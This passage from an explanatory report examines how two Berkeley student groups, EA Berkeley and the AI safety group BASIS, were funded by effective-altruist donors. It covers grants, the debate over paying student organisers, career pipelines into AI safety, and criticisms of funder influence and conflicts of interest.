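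Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure. In a profile on a funding website, Habryka lists LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Lighthaven venue among its projects. In the episode *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka*, the host mentions that Lightcone also runs offices in Berkeley and discloses using them for free.

Rohin Shah, who ran the effective altruism groups at both Berkeley and the University of Washington, is the clearest example of a student organiser who joined a Berkeley laboratory. According to *Rohin Shah*, a profile on CHAI's website, Shah began a doctorate in 2014 and joined CHAI in the fourth year of the degree, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. The interviewer Robert Wiblin notes that Shah now heads AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind.

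The timing makes it plausible that effective altruism influenced these careers. Cotra met Open Philanthropy staff through the student group a year before taking a job there, and Shah was teaching the Berkeley course before moving into AI safety. But Cotra and Habryka were organisers, and people who start a group or teach its course are already unusually committed. By 2015 Habryka was working with the Centre for Effective Altruism. All three might have found similar work through the wider movement, and Shah was already a computer science doctoral student.

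They are also easy to find because they succeeded. Nobody has published what happened to the 18 students in the 2015 class, or to similar Berkeley students who never joined.

The 58 people whom SPAR rejected in 2023 would make a better comparison group for accepted applicants than famous alumni would, because they wanted to join the same program at the same time. But mentors presumably chose the stronger applicants, who would probably have done better even without the program. The groups are also too small to reveal a moderate effect. If 20% of the rejected applicants later worked in AI safety, about 47% of the accepted applicants would have to do so for a standard comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

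With 6,000 applicants and several hundred places, Kairos could now measure SPAR's effect much better. It could ask mentors to rank their candidates, then follow the people just above and just below each cutoff for a few years. People who narrowly missed a place would resemble those who got in much more closely than the average rejected applicant does. But the result would apply to SPAR as Kairos runs it today, not to what BASIS did for Berkeley students in 2023.

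## Paying for the groups and the dispute over effective altruist money

EA Berkeley spent very little on itself in 2014–15. Giving students money to donate, paying organisers and running research projects all cost more. Apart from a small online fundraiser in 2015, the money the two Berkeley groups are known to have received came from funders connected to effective altruism.

### The known grants

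| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Good Ventures | Associated Students of the University of California, for EA Berkeley's class | $10,000 | Donations to charities chosen by students |
| October 2022 | EA Infrastructure Fund | EA Berkeley and the new AI safety group together | About $38,800 | Support for both groups |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley, for BASIS | $227,000 | AI safety education, research and policy |

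The 2022 grant is the least certain of the three, because the fund's report does not confirm it. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) covers grants from January 2022 to mid-June 2023, but it describes only a selection from 2023 and refers readers to a public database for the rest. The reported amount would have been ordinary for the fund, which in 2022 recommended funding 264 applications for a total of about $11.3 million, an average of nearly $43,000.

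Good Ventures gives no date or term for the BASIS grant. The grant was almost certainly made between autumn 2022, when BASIS began, and late 2025, when Open Philanthropy changed its name. Without the term, nobody can work out how much BASIS could spend each year.

The $227,000 grant is still very large for a student club. According to Open Philanthropy's 2025 terms, university groups commonly asked for $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses such as food, promotional materials and rooms. Even at $10,000 a year, the grant would last more than 22 years, so it presumably paid for something more expensive, such as staff or research.

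Neither group is known to have received a newer grant. But BASIS offered prizes and travel money for its hackathon in early 2026, so it must have had some funding then.

### A class with more money than it needed

In 2015 Cotra and Habryka planned to spend half of their $10,000 grant on giving games and half on the final project. The cost of the games depended on attendance, and the class was smaller than they had expected, so they spent only about $3,000 on the games. That left $7,000 for the project.

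This changed the purpose of most of the money, which Good Ventures had awarded for students to pass on to charities. The teachers asked whether they could use some of it in other ways, and Good Ventures agreed, although it had probably expected the games to take a larger share. The winning team planned to spend the money on its pledge events, which the organisers thought would probably raise more than they cost. In June 2015 they had not spent all the project money and expected to have some left over.

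The grant also reduced the group's need to raise money elsewhere. The organisers had planned a $3,000 matching fundraiser with The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving, but dropped it once the grant arrived. Their online fundraiser brought in about $250. A grant that paid $20 for each student at each meeting, up to a limit, would have avoided most of the surplus.

The organisers wanted to spend some of the following year's budget on helping students look for jobs and meet effective altruist organisations in the Bay Area. They also hoped to encourage promising students to apply for internships at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that then included Open Philanthropy, the source of this first small grant. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the group wanted to contribute to "things that are important to GiveWell".

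### Paying student organisers

Open Philanthropy started a grant program for university organisers in 2022. It typically paid American undergraduates the equivalent of $21 to $27 an hour, so a student who organised for ten hours a week over a 15-week semester would have received about $3,150 to $4,050. Organisers could spend up to a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject.

From 2022 to 2024, the program recommended about $5.9 million for organisers at more than 100 universities and other places. Berkeley is on Open Philanthropy's list, but the funder doesn't say how much went to each campus or name the groups. The Berkeley money could have gone to organisers of EA Berkeley, BASIS or both.

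SPAR's late start in 2023 is the most likely reason that BASIS had no funding ready for participants' computing costs. The organisers had about a month, but Open Philanthropy aimed to review applications within six weeks. The Centre for Effective Altruism could pay for some common group expenses within days, though these may not have included computing. It is also unclear why the grant reported for October 2022 could not cover the cost. Organisers planning a similar programme would do better to apply during the previous semester.

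Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate applicants at the end of 2024. It had found in surveys that stipends increased organisers' motivation and hours, and that a few organisers could not have done the work without them. But organisers also reported that other students often viewed the payments somewhat negatively, or said they avoided mentioning being paid. Open Philanthropy (2024) called the decision difficult, and reasoned that students already discussing unusual ideas should not also have to defend being paid for it.

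Habryka objected in a comment that if stipends were cost-effective, dropping them to look frugal wasted money and left organisers with a more awkward explanation to give. Another commenter replied that a student group exists largely to attract newcomers, so putting them off does real harm and is not merely a matter of appearances. The commenter added that paid organisers could do more work than volunteers without being better value.

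The reply is persuasive, particularly because the surveys relied on what paid organisers said about their own effectiveness. Its weakness is that some students can't afford to volunteer. A third commenter suggested keeping stipends for students with financial need and capping them at normal campus wages, which would have preserved much of the benefit at lower cost. Open Philanthropy continued to pay graduate students.

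The two Berkeley groups now have different funders to apply to. Effective altruism groups apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which took over their funding from Open Philanthropy. When the change was announced, the Centre was still considering whether to fund organisers' time.

AI safety groups apply for funding from Kairos, which took over this role in July 2025. Kairos offers groups in its Pathfinder Fellowship $500 to start, then a longer-term budget that organisers draft with a mentor's help. Groups that don't need a mentor can apply for funding alone at any time. If a group has no legal entity, its organisers get a payment card with a spending limit through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handles money and administration for other projects.

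### One funder at several stages

A Berkeley student could join BASIS, intern at CHAI, become a MATS fellow and then do a doctorate in a university laboratory, with Open Philanthropy money supporting every stage. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $2,641,368 for MATS, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023). Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists a May 2025 grant, also recommended by Open Philanthropy, of $2,587,634 over three years for computing power for the laboratory of Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, who works on AI safety.

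Sources differ on the size of Open Philanthropy's grant for CHAI's interns. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists $500,000 over two years for stipends, software and computing. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, a third-party copy of the grant record, lists $1,050,000 and notes that the amount changed in May 2025. The larger figure is probably the current one.

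These grants did not fund student groups, so adding them to the BASIS grant would greatly exaggerate what the groups received. MATS takes fellows from many places, and Steinhardt's computing power is for faculty, graduate students and other researchers. The grants matter here because a student who moves between these programs may keep depending on the same source of money.

The EA Infrastructure Fund was not a wholly independent alternative to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended $4,929,000 for the fund to pass on to other projects, and in 2023 it promised to add $2 for every $1 the fund raised from other donors, up to a limit. Barnes and Zhang report that the fund's former chair also worked at Open Philanthropy. It isn't clear whether any Open Philanthropy money went into the 2022 Berkeley grant.

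Groups also had fewer funders to choose from. The EA Infrastructure Fund stopped taking applications from effective altruism groups at universities after Open Philanthropy started its organiser program, according to the fund's *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*. The fund directed them to Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a long-standing Open Philanthropy grantee.

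### The case for funding student groups

Supporters think that too few people work on preventing an AI catastrophe and that students are unusually free to change their plans. A group can give them a first reading list, people to talk to and an introduction to a researcher, for much less than the cost of employing someone. Open Philanthropy said its data showed that student groups often had a large effect on whether graduates took jobs with "altruistic impact", but it didn't include the data in its 2024 announcement.

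The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, Chin and Rodskog's Kairos-funded project to start new groups, gives more specific reasons. It cites a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. It also reports that strong students can go from vague interest to a full-time job within 6 to 12 months, and that only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group.

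The survey is good evidence that many people in the field passed through student groups, but much weaker evidence that the groups caused them to enter the field, since the sample did not include people who tried a group and left.

The BASIS grant should also be compared with other uses of the same money. At MATS's 2026 rate of $5,000 a month, $227,000 would pay the stipends of about 20 fellows for one ten-week program, though not for their mentors, offices or computing. Supporters of student groups would answer that MATS can only choose from people who have already heard of AI safety. That is reasonable, but it makes the value of BASIS depend on how many of its members had their first serious introduction to the subject there.

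### Objections and replies

The best-known press account of this funding is Nitasha Tiku's July 2023 report in The Washington Post. It described how donors linked to effective altruism were paying for AI safety groups at elite universities, with Stanford as the main example. At the time, Open Philanthropy was still paying undergraduate organisers. The arrangements have since changed, but most of the objections still apply.

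Critics of the wider movement argue that its money steers students towards seeing a future catastrophe as the greatest danger from AI, and away from harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The funding terms partly support this objection. Open Philanthropy limited its 2025 program to topics relevant to preventing global catastrophes, so a club concerned mainly with biased hiring software would have struggled to qualify.

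Supporters can reply that a funder is entitled to specialise, and that the program accepted groups working on policy, biosecurity and forecasting as well as technical research. BASIS also let hackathon teams write about deepfakes and the effects of data centers on communities, neither of which requires belief in an AI catastrophe. BASIS therefore has some freedom in choosing topics, but students with other concerns may or may not be able to find comparable money for their own group.

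A second worry is that a few people decide which ideas and careers receive support. Open Philanthropy's transfer of student funding to Kairos and the Centre for Effective Altruism only partly addresses this. The people making decisions are now closer to the groups, but Kairos also mentors organisers and runs SPAR, so a student leader who falls out with Kairos could lose access to both as well as funding. Kairos had only three staff in January 2026.

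Supporters might say that few other donors were willing to pay, and that no single funder chooses who gets each place. For example, mentors select SPAR participants. Habryka's public criticism is evidence that receiving this money does not make people permanently loyal to the funder. But Habryka had run an organisation for years by then, and an undergraduate hoping for a first fellowship has more reason to keep quiet.

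The movement's ties to AI companies also draw suspicion. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Good Ventures, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, joined the company in 2025. Critics fear that student groups will supply such companies with talented staff and make their work look safer than it is.

People who own part of an AI company have a conflict of interest, since they can benefit from its success even if they sincerely want it to be safe. This remains true even if, as the usual reply goes, companies building powerful AI need safety researchers inside them. It also remains true when some of the same funder's money makes it easier to work elsewhere, for instance by letting Steinhardt's laboratory run larger experiments without borrowing a company's computers.

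The argument continued in 2026 in the comments on Kairos's announcement, but the criticism there was about a national funder and its training programs. The 2024 argument over stipends was about student groups in general, and Tiku focused on Stanford. None of the commenters, nor Tiku, made specific allegations about how EA Berkeley or BASIS used its money.

### Signs of undue influence

A shared funder is a reason to look for undue influence at Berkeley, but proving it would take evidence of what the funder required or what students were not told. The known conditions are mild. On its application form, Open Philanthropy asked organisers to agree that, if funded, they would review the Centre for Effective Altruism's guidance on member wellbeing, even if their group had nothing to do with effective altruism. Applicants also described their plans for the coming term, so the funder could favour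 plans it liked without demanding changes.

A right to approve readings or speakers would be much more serious, as would a condition tying renewal to how many members took jobs at particular organisations. The BASIS grant agreement would show whether the grant had any such terms. Because UC Berkeley is a public university, anyone can request the agreement under the California Public Records Act.

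BASIS adapted its policy syllabus from one by Harvard students, so the syllabus shows no sign of direct control by a funder. But Open Philanthropy also lists Harvard among the places where it paid organisers. Groups with the same funder may teach similar material simply because they borrow from each other.

Open Philanthropy invited applications to develop courses on topics relevant to its grantmaking, and recommended $10,350 for Trevor Woolley to teach "How to analyze EA causes using the tools of economics" at Berkeley. This is the clearest example of a funder influencing what Berkeley students could study, but it may have nothing to do with either group. The title resembles that of EA Berkeley's 2025 course, Economic Tools for Effective Altruism, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the grant paid for the group's course.

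Ties between organisers and funders are less troubling when students can see them. When Cotra told Open Philanthropy about the 2015 grant, she was both an organiser and a summer research analyst at GiveWell, and the published summary lists both roles. The connection is harder for a new BASIS member to notice because the group's statements of purpose do not mention effective altruism, although the Open Philanthropy team behind its grant used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a major moral priority.

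The funder announced the grant publicly, so nobody hid the connection, but few students read grant notices before joining a club. BASIS could solve the problem by naming its current funders on every application form.
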